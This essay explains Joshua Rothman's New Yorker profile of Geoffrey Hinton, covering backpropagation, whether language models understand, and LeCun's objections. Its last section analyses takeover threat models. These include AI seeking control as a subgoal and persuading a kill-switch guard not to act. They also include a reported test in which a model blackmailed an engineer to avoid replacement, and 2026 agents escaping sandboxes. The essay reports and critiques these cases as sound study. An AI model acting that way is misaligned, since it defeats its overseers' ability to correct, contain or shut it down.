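# Joshua Rothman's 2023 New Yorker profile of Geoffrey Hinton

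## The profile and its background

*Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* is a profile of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton by the journalist Joshua Rothman. The New Yorker published it online on 13 November 2023 and in the 20 November print issue as "Metamorphosis". It runs to about 10,000 words and recounts a visit to the island in Ontario's Georgian Bay where Hinton spends much of the warmer months. It covers the technology Hinton spent his working life on and why he now fears it.

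Hinton was born in London in 1947. He studied experimental psychology at Cambridge, earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Edinburgh in 1978, taught at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and became a professor at Toronto in 1987, according to the introduction to his Nobel lecture, transcribed by The Singju Post (2024). Journalists call him "the godfather of AI" because he kept working on neural networks, the kind of system behind nearly all of today's AI, through decades when most of his colleagues thought they were a dead end. Rothman was The New Yorker's ideas editor when he wrote the profile. He had trained to be an English professor, joined the magazine in 2012 and had been covering AI for some years, as he told Nieman Storyboard, a site about the craft of journalism that reprinted the profile with his annotations.

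Three events explain the profile's timing. In November 2022 OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months, according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023). Then, on 1 May 2023, The New York Times (2023) reported that Hinton had resigned from Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He had not wanted to criticise Google or its competitors in public while he worked there. He had long believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he gave up that belief in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much larger amounts of text.

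Hinton's resignation was not a protest against Google in particular. He told the Times that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but that it was now racing to match Microsoft, which had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Fortune (2023), summarising the interview, repeated the praise but left out that it applied only until the previous year. The third event was the magazine's decision to devote an issue to AI. In the radio programme transcribed in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the New Yorker's editor, David Remnick, places the profile "at the very center" of that issue.

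### Neural networks and the approach Hinton rejected

A neural network is a computer system of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns by changing the strengths of its connections. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and sends on a signal that depends on the total. In the radio interview he recorded with Rothman at the end of the visit, Hinton said that neurons in the brain receive inputs, and "if they get enough input, they go ping."

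A network's weights are the numbers that store the strengths of its connections, and they hold whatever the network has learned. Programmers write the procedure for changing the weights, but their values come from the training data, so even the people who build a network have trouble saying what any one weight means. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) compares the network that the physicist John Hopfield worked with in 1982, which had 30 units and 435 connections, with large language models, which can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

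When Hinton was a doctoral student in the 1970s, the great majority of AI researchers, unlike him, were "symbolists", who held that knowing something means having concepts and rules that people could write down. On this view, in Rothman's example, a machine knows what ketchup is once it can connect the word to other concepts such as "sauce", "tomato" and "French fries". A large project called Cyc set out to enter such facts and rules by hand, along with their exceptions. Birds fly, for example, except for penguins and birds with damaged wings, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

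Hinton thought this too rigid and too focused on the kind of reasoning that philosophers and linguists are good at. Plenty of animals behave intelligently without concepts that can be put into words. With the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart, he argued that a mind spreads its knowledge over many small features. "Chimpanzee" would then be a pattern of activity across features such as furriness and wildness, and "gorilla" a slightly different pattern across many of the same features. If the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it will also predict that gorillas do, because the gorilla pattern uses most of the connections that changed. Nobody has to enter a rule about gorillas. The drawback is a risk of confusion, since features can combine into an animal that does not exist. The approach therefore depends on a good method for setting the weights of the connections.

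A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT. During training, the network predicts the next word in a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the network's weights. Nobody has to label the text first because the correct answer is already in it. The main dispute in the profile is whether such a system understands anything.

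### Backpropagation

When a network with many layers gives a wrong answer, any of its millions of weights may have contributed to the error. Backpropagation, the method used to adjust the weights, works backward from the error to find how much each one contributed, then adjusts each one.

Rothman explains the method through a nightmarish court. The top layer of the network is a jury, and a judge tells the jurors that their verdict was wrong. The jurors work out that three of them did most to lead the others astray. Those three identify the parents, teachers and pundits who misinformed them, and these people must in turn identify their own bad influences, and so on down through the layers. Once the blame has reached the bottom, everyone listens a little less to the people who misled them and a little more to the people who were right, and the next case begins. Each person represents a unit,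 and how much one person listens to another represents a weight.

A small calculation helps show how much blame to assign, which the picture leaves vague. It uses a network with a single weight, which multiplies its input by the weight and outputs the result. The input is 2 and the weight is 0.5, so the output is 1, but the right answer is 3.

1. Measure the error: output minus right answer, or 1 − 3 = −2.
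2. Find the weight's share in it. Because the input is 2, any small change in the weight changes the output by twice as much, so multiply the error by the input: −2 × 2 = −4. (In calculus terms, this is the derivative of half the squared error with respect to the weight.) The minus sign means that a larger weight would make the error smaller.
3. Move the weight a small step in the direction that helps. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9.
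4. Run the network again. The output is now 1.8, and the gap has shrunk from 2 to 1.2. Another round takes the weight to 1.14 and the gap to 0.72. The weight creeps toward 1.5, where the answer is exactly right.

The example so far has only one weight, so the error has not had to pass backward through another. Suppose the input of 2 was itself the product of an earlier weight, also 2, and a starting input of 1. The error of −2 passes back through the later weight and becomes −2 × 0.5 = −1. Multiplying this by the starting input of 1 gives the earlier weight a share of −1, compared with −4 for the later one. In the first round, the earlier weight therefore moves from 2 to 2.1 and the later one from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the output to 1.89. A deep network repeats this multiplication layer by layer for all its weights, over a great many examples.

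Hinton never much liked backpropagation, which he calls "so unsatisfying intellectually". He preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network that he and Terrence Sejnowski devised in 1983. It strengthens the connections between units that are active together when it is shown real data, and weakens those between units that are active together when it generates, or "dreams", its own data. It learns without a backward pass or any outside judgment of its output, and Hinton was convinced that the brain must learn in a similar way. But large Boltzmann machines were far too slow, and their built-in randomness tended to overwhelm them, whereas backpropagation, in his words, "just works better".

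### From the 1986 paper to Google

Hinton did not invent backpropagation, and Rothman does not say he did. Several researchers had explored it from the 1960s on. In a short paper in *Nature* in 1986, Hinton, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed how well it could work in a network with several layers. Such a network develops useful internal features without anyone specifying them. For instance, one that learns to read handwriting may develop layers that respond to lines, curves or edges.

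For the next two decades the results were modest, and the profile gives two practical reasons. The first is that a network learning to sort pictures needs training data that people have labeled correctly. For ImageNet, a collection led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, people sorted more than fourteen million images into twenty thousand categories by hand.

The other reason is computing power. In the early 1970s the mathematician James Lighthill advised the British government that AI research had no plausible chance of success. Hinton tells Rothman that Lighthill "was right" if one assumed, as everyone did, that computers might become a thousand times faster but never a billion times faster. He adds that if he had left a program running on a fast research computer since 1985, the best systems of 2023 would catch up with it in under a second. That implies a speedup of more than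 a billion times, consistent with his first remark, because about 1.2 billion seconds passed between 1985 and 2023.

The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his Toronto students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, an eight-layer network that learned to recognise the objects in ImageNet's photographs. The three formed a company and sold it to Google for 44 million dollars, and from 2013 Hinton divided his time between Google and the university until he resigned from Google. Sutskever later became chief scientist of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. In 2024, a year after the profile appeared, Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Although a competing method had prevailed over the Boltzmann machine, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave it the most prominence in its popular account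 of the work.

### Does Hinton regret the work?

The two best-known accounts of Hinton in 2023 seem to contradict each other about whether he regrets his work. In May, The New York Times reported that a part of him now regretted his life's work. In November, Rothman wrote that people often ask Hinton whether he regrets it, and answered, "He doesn't." Rothman adds that Hinton had recently replied to a journalist with a link to Edith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". He explains that when Hinton started, nobody thought the technology would succeed, and later nobody thought it would succeed so quickly.

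Neither account quotes Hinton using the word "regret" about himself. The Times paraphrases him carefully, but Fortune dropped the words "a part of" when it repeated the story. The Times does quote him saying that he consoles himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

In remarks that Firstpost carried after the Nobel announcement, Hinton distinguished two kinds of regret. One is guilt at having done something you should not have done. The other is felt by someone who would do the same again in similar circumstances but fears that it may not end well. Hinton said he has the second kind: "In the same circumstances, I'd do the same again." If the Times was reporting the second kind and Rothman was denying the first, both were right.

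This reading is probably correct, but the record is a little less clear. Hinton would have little need for a consoling excuse if he felt no guilt. The Times also reported that when people used to ask him how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb, saying that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. So people had raised the danger with him, and he had a reply ready. That does not fit well with his later explanation, which Sun (2025) reported, that he does not feel guilty because he was not very aware of the risks at the time.

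Both can perhaps be true of someone who knew of the danger but thought it remote. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said that he wished he had worried sooner, and that he had always thought superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was a long way off. His doubts about the technology have not eased. Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026) reports that he addressed a briefing on AI for US senators in September 2026. TechRadar took the headline *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* from his remark that the world might have been better off without AI.

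### The argument in brief

Rothman told Nieman Storyboard that the piece centres on whether artificial intelligence is "actually a kind of real intelligence". Hinton argues that it is, because a system cannot become really good at predicting words without understanding them. He thinks it may also be a better kind than ours, because digital intelligence, his term for a system that stores its weights as numbers, can copy what it has learned exactly from one machine to another, which a brain cannot do. He also expects any capable system to find that gaining control helps with almost every goal. For him, the research question is how to prevent such a system from ever wanting control, and "nobody knows the answer."

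## Whether digital intelligence understands, and whether it surpasses ours

Hinton claims that systems like ChatGPT understand what people write to them. He also claims that digital intelligence acquires knowledge better than brains do and may soon be well ahead of ours. Someone could accept either claim without the other, and the evidence for them is quite different.

### The argument from prediction

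People unimpressed by chatbots often call them "glorified autocomplete", after the phone feature that suggests the next word. Hinton accepts the label, but he tells Rothman that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said", and that this is the only way. On this view, training a system to predict well makes it understand.

A joke had helped to persuade Hinton. When Fox News asked him for an interview, he came up with the reply, "Fox News is an oxy moron." For fun, he asked ChatGPT to explain it. ChatGPT first said the line meant that Fox News broadcasts fake news. After Hinton pointed out the space between "oxy" and "moron", it suggested a second meaning, that the channel is as addictive as the painkiller OxyContin. The answer astonished him. The episode is suggestive, but the first reading is a familiar kind of joke, and ChatGPT found the second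 only after a hint.

Hinton also answers the complaint that a system built from human writing can only rearrange that writing. He says his own body consists of bits of other animals he has eaten, but that describing him that way would be very misleading. He then shows Rothman a dead dragonfly that he caught just after it hatched. Its larva had turned to "soup", from which a quite different insect had formed. The larva stands for the training data and the dragonfly for the AI. The comparison shows that a thing's ingredients need not limit what it becomes, but it gives no reason to think that a language model actually understands.

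Hinton calls the symbolists' view that humans are reasoning machines nonsense. He thinks we are "analogy machines", with a little reasoning on top to catch the analogies that give wrong answers. In the radio interview that WNYC Studios transcribed, he asked Rothman to imagine stopping halfway through writing a sentence. The next word comes to mind because it fits, though the writer has no idea why, and the choice draws on more or less everything the writer ever learned. "You're just an auto-complete device," Hinton told him. Rothman later told Nieman Storyboard that he took this to mean an unconscious, statistical process does a large part of our thinking, maybe most of it. If so, anyone who objects that machines are just "autocomplete" must make the same objection to people, though it remains to be shown that the machine's process works like ours.

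### Does good prediction require understanding?

The crudest way to predict text is to memorise it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Real models cannot rely on this method alone. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ different strings of twenty words, and the largest models train on a few times 10¹³ words. Most of those strings are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any training data to include them all, so a model has to compress the text it trains on. The dispute is whether it compresses the text into a working model of the things described or into a large collection of shortcuts.

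Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe experiments on Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict Othello moves from lists of moves, without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained separate programs, called probes, to identify from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When they altered the internal record of a single disc, the network responded with moves that were legal only on the altered board, which showed that it was using the record to choose its moves. Near the end of a game, however, it seemed to rely less on this record and more on shortcuts.

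The best evidence against Hinton's "only way" comes from planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path, and Isaac Newton later explained the path with a law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its predictions scored above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further on examples of the forces acting on the planets, to test whether it would extend them to new cases as Newton's law does. It did not, and its predicted forces fitted a different, nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly found the correct law every time. The same team found that networks trained on Othello often got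 the full board wrong but the legal moves right, because they had recovered "enough of" the board for the task.

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and their network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used the raw coordinates instead and added noise to the training examples. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a whole curve and instead learned to compute forces, as Newton had.

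Training for accurate prediction can therefore produce either a model that only fits curves or one that reasons more like a physicist. Understanding is useful for prediction but not necessary, so Hinton's claim is too strong as he states it. He could fairly reply that orbits are narrow training data. Shortcuts for predicting physics textbooks fail on court transcripts or jokes, so varied text rewards understanding far more than a list of positions does. That is plausible, but it turns his proof into a prediction that training will produce understanding, and testing that prediction requires looking inside the models.

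In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it". As Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) recounts, the concept "rabbit" was active before the second line began, and the model wrote a line that led up to it. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

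They found intermediate steps in factual questions too. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated "Texas" before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that intermediate step with "California", the model answered "Sacramento". In a LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gave an example of why looking ahead helps a model predict text. To write "An astronomer" rather than "A astronomer", a model must choose the noun before it writes the article.

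These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models only match surface patterns, but they are incomplete. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one model can hold real concepts, facts and even principles alongside memorised fragments and shallow tricks. They think it makes little sense to ask whether a model understands in general, because the answer depends on the task. A model's answers also do not always reveal what it has learned. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, found that models trained to write plans could distinguish valid from invalid actions internally even when the probabilities they assigned to those actions did not.

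The best evidence from behaviour comes from mathematics. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton was delighted in May 2026 that an AI had just proved one of Paul Erdős's theorems with a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply. It was one of several open problems that AI systems settled that year. No training text contained the proof, so the system cannot have memorised it.

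This supports the conclusion more than it supports the argument from prediction. As Hinton explained at the same event, an AI working in mathematics can make its own conjectures, test them and learn from the failures, much as the Go program AlphaGo did once it stopped copying expert moves. He thinks language models can improve in a similar way. If a model's reasoning leads to a conclusion that contradicts what it already believes, it can learn from the contradiction without any new data. A system that learns this way has much more than next-word prediction to push it toward understanding.

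### Confabulation

Chatbots sometimes make up plausible answers, which researchers call "hallucinating". Hinton prefers "confabulating", because the invented answers are more like false memories than false perceptions. His example is John Dean, President Nixon's White House counsel, who described conversations about Watergate before he knew that tapes of them existed. Dean mixed up who had said what, but Hinton says he got the gist right. In Hinton's view, all memory works this way, and "telling the truth is just making it up correctly", because nothing in the mind distinguishes invention from recall.

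Anthropic's work supports his choice of word. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default, but a feature that responds to familiar names switches that default off. The model answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declines those about the unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers switched on the feature by hand, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur naturally when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. This is a failure of memory, as Hinton would expect, but it also shows that the model has a rough mechanism for separating recall from invention, and that it invents answers when this mechanism fails.

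The model also confabulates about itself. It adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, it describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. In the radio interview, Hinton said that writers, similarly, can explain their choice of a word only by making up a story afterwards. Rothman treats ChatGPT's inventions as both a flaw and a sign of humanlike intelligence. They are a weak sign, since a system that understood nothing would make things up too.

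### Why copies learn faster than brains

Hinton's second claim rests on how each kind of intelligence stores what it learns. A digital network's weights are a list of numbers, so if every computer running the network broke, engineers could start it again on another one from a saved copy. In a brain, the connection strengths are part of the tissue, so "if the brain dies, the knowledge dies". Engineers can also copy the list to make ten thousand identical networks, have each study something different, and then pool what they learn.

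A small network that multiplies each of two inputs by its own weight and adds the results can show how the pooling works. Two copies start with both weights at 0.5. Copy A trains on an example with inputs 2 and 0, for which the right answer is 3. Copy B trains on one with inputs 0 and 2, for which the right answer is −1. The backpropagation rule worked through earlier, with the same step size of 0.1, raises copy A's first weight by 0.4 and lowers copy B's second weight by 0.4. Averaging over the two copies gives changes of +0.2 to the first weight and −0.2 to the second, which both copies then apply.

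| | First weight | Second weight | Answer to A's example (right: 3) | Answer to B's example (right: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy A after its own lesson | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Copy B after its own lesson | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Both copies after averaging | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Copy B now does better on an example it was never trained on. Each copy has lost half of its own gain, but further rounds make up for that and move the weights toward 1.5 and −0.5, where both answers are right.

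The method depends on each weight doing the same job in every copy. Suppose a third network is wired differently, so that its first weight handles the second input. If it adopts the pooled changes, its answer to A's example drops from 1 to 0.6, further from the right answer than before. People have the same problem. Hinton told Rothman on the radio that their two brains are wired differently, so one man's connection strengths would be no use to the other.

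In the abstract of an October 2023 public lecture in Toronto, announced in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Visionary Thinkers*, Hinton says this pooling lets chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. His best-known critic, Yann LeCun, relies on it too. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and ran AI research at Meta when the profile appeared, has since proposed an open model called Tapestry. In the plan described by The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, each country would train a copy on its own private data, and a central server would average the results.

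People have to share knowledge through language, which is much slower. Rothman remarked on the radio that to pass on what he had learned, he had to write a 10,000-word article and someone else had to stay awake through it. Networks can also teach by example. Hinton devised a method called distillation, in which a large network trains a smaller one by giving it the probabilities of several answers as well as the right one. He compares it to an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian, but a peculiar one with aspects like a Raphael. The student learns something about both painters from one painting. Distillation works between networks of different designs because the smaller network needs only the larger one's outputs. But the smaller network still has to learn from examples, whereas an exact copy would have the knowledge at once.

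Pooling speeds up whatever learning is already going on, but this has no bearing on whether the copies understand anything. A thousand copies of Vafa and colleagues' network could pool their changes and predict orbits even better, yet they might be no closer to a law of gravity.

### Mortal computing

In his last years at Google, Hinton worked on mortal computing, in which what one machine learns can't be copied to another. The weights would be built into the hardware, as they are in a brain, and a chip would learn through changes in how well its parts conduct electricity. No two chips would be quite alike, so each would have to "go to school", and what it learned would be lost with it. In return, Hinton told Rothman, a system might run on thirty watts instead of a megawatt. Rothman adds that a world of cheap, separate machines could support billions of different minds, each learning continuously,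 whereas companies train today's models once and then release them.

Such a chip needs a new way to learn. Backpropagation can calculate how much each part of the network contributed to an error only if it has an accurate account of what that part did, and nobody has one for a chip full of small irregularities. In his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton proposed replacing the backward pass with a second forward one. The network processes real data in one pass and false data in the other, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false. Hinton's Boltzmann machine similarly learned by comparing real data with data it generated itself. In his early tests on small problems, the new method was somewhat slower than backpropagation and did not generalise quite as well.

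That weakness is partly why he changed his mind. According to the Toronto abstract, digital machines have two advantages: they can pool their weight changes, and they can use backpropagation, which scales better than any method yet found for analog hardware. A young analog machine can learn from an old one only by mimicking its outputs, which Hinton calls "slow and painful". He concluded that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biology. His argument is about how much a system can learn when energy is plentiful. It doesn't settle how much a system learns from each hour of experience, and there is still a strong case that brains do better on that measure.

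### Text without experience

Sceptics object that a language model learns about a world it does not inhabit. On this view, someone who knows the word "hot" only through other words lacks something that a burnt hand would supply and more words cannot. In 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called language models "interactive fiction", trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg reports that Marcus quoted Pope Leo XIV in support: "True comprehension comes from experience, not text approximation."

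Othello-GPT is a partial answer, since it formed a representation of the board from lists of moves alone. But a list of moves records a game of Othello completely, which no amount of writing can do for a physical place such as a kitchen.

Hinton goes further than most of the people his critics argue against, holding that neural networks can have feelings because he defines a feeling as an inclination to act. On this definition, to feel angry is to say what you would do if nothing held you back. He recalls a robot in 1973 that could not recognise the parts of a toy car in a pile and bashed them across the table, which we would call frustration in a person. Marcus's objection is strongest here, because the definition covers what the robot did but not whether it experienced anything.

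LeCun objects that text alone will never produce human-level AI. In *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he says a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At about three bytes each, that is roughly 100 terabytes, nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes, at some two megabytes a second over about 16,000 waking hours.

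The arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats what it saw the second before, whereas people write things down because they seem worth recording. Children born blind take in far less data and still learn to understand the world, though touch and movement teach them much that text does not.

### The teenage driver and the cat

LeCun's stronger evidence is what machines cannot do. In the profile, he points out that any teenager can learn to drive in twenty hours with hardly any supervision, and that any cat can climb across furniture to reach the top of a shelf. He acknowledged in 2023 that self-driving cars existed, but said they required maps of whole cities, hundreds of engineers and hundreds of thousands of hours of training.

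Those cars are now an ordinary business. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In September 2026 it provided about 357,000 rides a week in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). This shows that machines can drive, which LeCun had not denied. It does not answer his point about how little practice a teenager needs, and he still observes that no car can drive itself everywhere a person can.

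Copying makes up for some of this slowness in learning. If a car needs 200,000 hours of training and a teenager needs twenty, one car needs as much training as 10,000 teenagers. But the company has to train only one car, and can then copy the skill to all the others. For a job that thousands of machines will do in much the same way, a slow learner that can be copied may well be more useful than a fast one that can't. The advantage shrinks when each task is new, as it is for a robot in a stranger's house.

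LeCun has made that case since he left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which has raised more than a billion dollars. In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) argues that AI can win the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot clear the dinner table because it lacks a world model. Such a system predicts the state of the world after a given action, which lets it plan. Language models can handle text because they can score every possible next word. No system can do that for every pixel of the next video frame, so his networks predict a simplified description of the scene and ignore unpredictable details, such as the droplets of a splash.

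Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted in October. They say it demonstrates that a small model with the right data can represent the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If the result holds up, size does not make up for the wrong kind of data, though the larger model could still represent the world to some degree.

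LeCun has also made a partial concession. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI reproduces knowledge people already have, but he made a large exception for mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) quotes him defining intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks and solve new problems "without any prior training", which he says language models lack. But a system that proves an open conjecture has solved a new problem, even if it first trained on a great deal of other mathematics.

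LeCun remains sure that machines will take longer to understand the physical world. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that within five years researchers might, at best, be convinced that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence. He disagrees with Hinton here about what machines must learn from and how soon they will catch up. The world models he is building are also digital neural networks, so if one ever learns to drive in twenty hours, its owners will be able to copy it.

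## Loss of control, misuse and whether AI can be stopped

In the radio interview that WNYC Studios transcribed, Hinton said that the worry that people could use AI to do harm and the worry that AI could take control away from people are "very distinct" and have "quite different solutions". A system that always did exactly what its owner wanted would never take over, but it would be a better weapon for a dictator than an unruly system would. A ban on AI weapons would not stop a system built for peaceful uses from trying to gain control.

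### Misuse and autonomous weapons

Hinton's example of misuse is Vladimir Putin creating an autonomous weapon and giving it the goal of killing Ukrainians. Such a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. According to the profile, Hinton wants these weapons outlawed, while the US military is developing them. TIME reported that, years earlier, he had signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

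No treaty bans autonomous weapons yet. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed limits for more than a decade, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has asked for a binding treaty by 2026.

Hinton doubts that governments will agree to a ban. He told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that countries cooperate when their interests match, but that their interests conflict on autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and fake videos. He may be too pessimistic, since rival countries did agree to ban chemical weapons, though armies had found those of limited use. He is more hopeful that countries will cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, because no government wants one.

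### From an airport to a takeover

Hinton's argument about loss of control has four steps.

1. To be effective, a system must be able to create subgoals, which are goals it adopts because they help it reach another goal. On the radio, Hinton used Rothman's journey home as an example. To get back to the United States, Rothman would first have to get to an airport, and nobody would need to tell him so.
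2. One subgoal helps with almost any goal, and that is to get more control.
3. A capable system will realise this. It will also realise that people might interfere, and that it could get on with its task better if they didn't.
4. It can act on this just by talking. Keeping it away from networks and machinery would not help, because it could persuade people to do things for it. Hinton's comparison in the profile is with Donald Trump, who could invade the Capitol "with words".

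A simple count shows why the second step is plausible. Suppose a system can bring about any of ten outcomes while it is running, and an eleventh, in which nothing happens, only once it is switched off. If its goal is one of the eleven, picked at random, staying on helps in ten cases out of eleven. Hinton similarly told Zhao that an AI agent will want to stay in existence because otherwise it can't achieve anything else. But developers do not pick goals at random, so the count describes what to expect if nobody has taken any care over a system's goals.

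The argument depends most on its third step, where Hinton moves from an AI system noticing that control would help to the system trying to get it. Rothman could have reached the airport sooner by stealing Hinton's boat. He presumably wasn't tempted, because he cared about things besides getting home. Likewise, an AI system whose goals ruled out seeking control might see that control would be useful without trying to get it.

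Hinton described the alignment problem on the radio as giving AI systems goals that make them do useful things for us and "never ever want to take over". He said nobody knows how to do this, and he agreed with Rothman that a law against making an AI that could go wrong would not help, since nobody would know how to comply with it.

Hinton has since complained to Zhao that aligning AI with human values makes no sense because people's values conflict. He compared it to asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines at right angles. This is a fair objection to some talk of alignment, but it does not affect the problem he described to Rothman, because people who disagree about bombing cities can still agree that a machine should not take over.

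Hinton cites an experiment as evidence that AI already tries to preserve itself. In it, a model learned from emails that an engineer who might turn it off was having an affair, and threatened to reveal it. He says the model did this spontaneously. But Anthropic, which ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, had made up the emails and arranged the situation so that the model could do little except blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The test shows that a model can devise such a plan and act on it, but it is poor evidence of how often one would do so in ordinary use.

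The fourth step is Hinton's reason for dismissing kill switches, which former Google head Eric Schmidt had suggested. Hinton told Zhao that a much smarter AI would tell the switch's guard that using it would cut off the electricity and starve the world. One could design a switch whose guard never talks to the AI, but it would be harder to solve the problem if the warning were true. If power stations and food supplies came to depend on the system, turning it off would be a disaster even if nobody had been tricked.

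### LeCun's replies, and the spiders

LeCun told Rothman that he was not scared of AI. He thought it would be "relatively easy" to design systems whose objectives align with ours. He also said that the desire to dominate "has to do with testosterone", not intelligence.

LeCun's remark about testosterone doesn't answer Hinton's argument, which does not require a desire to dominate. On the radio, Hinton described a chess computer that has no ego thinking about winning but is wired to try to win. A system could seek control in the same way, as a means to a mundane goal. LeCun's other reply is more relevant. If developers can easily give AI systems objectives that match ours, the third step fails. But he offers no method in the profile, and he needs one to support his claim that this will be easy.

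Rothman answers LeCun with the example of the spiders at Hinton's cottage, which had covered the windows with webs and expanded their territory without wanting to dominate. He also points to ant colonies, which have no central brain and do not "want" anything, but find food, cross rivers and kill competitors in vast numbers.

These examples show that a thing can expand without wanting to. They are a weaker guide to AI, because the expansion is a result of evolution, in which spiders that spread left more descendants than those that did not. Developers train a language model to predict text and complete tasks, which does not reward spreading in a comparable way. That might change if many AI systems competed for computing power, since the ones that got more of it could run more copies, but Rothman does not make this argument. The spiders also do not illustrate Hinton's argument, because his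 AI seeks control after working out that control is useful, which no spider does. Rothman writes that either man could be right.

### The rogue agents of 2026

Some evidence bearing on the dispute emerged in 2026. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, repeatedly did things their developers had not authorised. Some escaped the sandboxes, or closed test environments, meant to contain them.

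LeCun told Fortune on 1 October that he had "zero concerns" about the rogue agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun blamed poor oversight and design for the incidents, which include a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and said that many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

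LeCun's explanation fits Hinton's argument better than he seems to think. If the agents were only doing what people had asked, things went wrong without anyone giving them a bad goal. They found unauthorised ways to reach ordinary goals, as one would expect from systems that create their own subgoals. LeCun is surely right that a better sandbox would have contained more of them.

The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI seeks control in general. An agent that broke out of a sandbox only to finish its job would have removed one obstacle. Gathering access that the job did not require, or keeping access after the job was done, would be closer to what Hinton fears.

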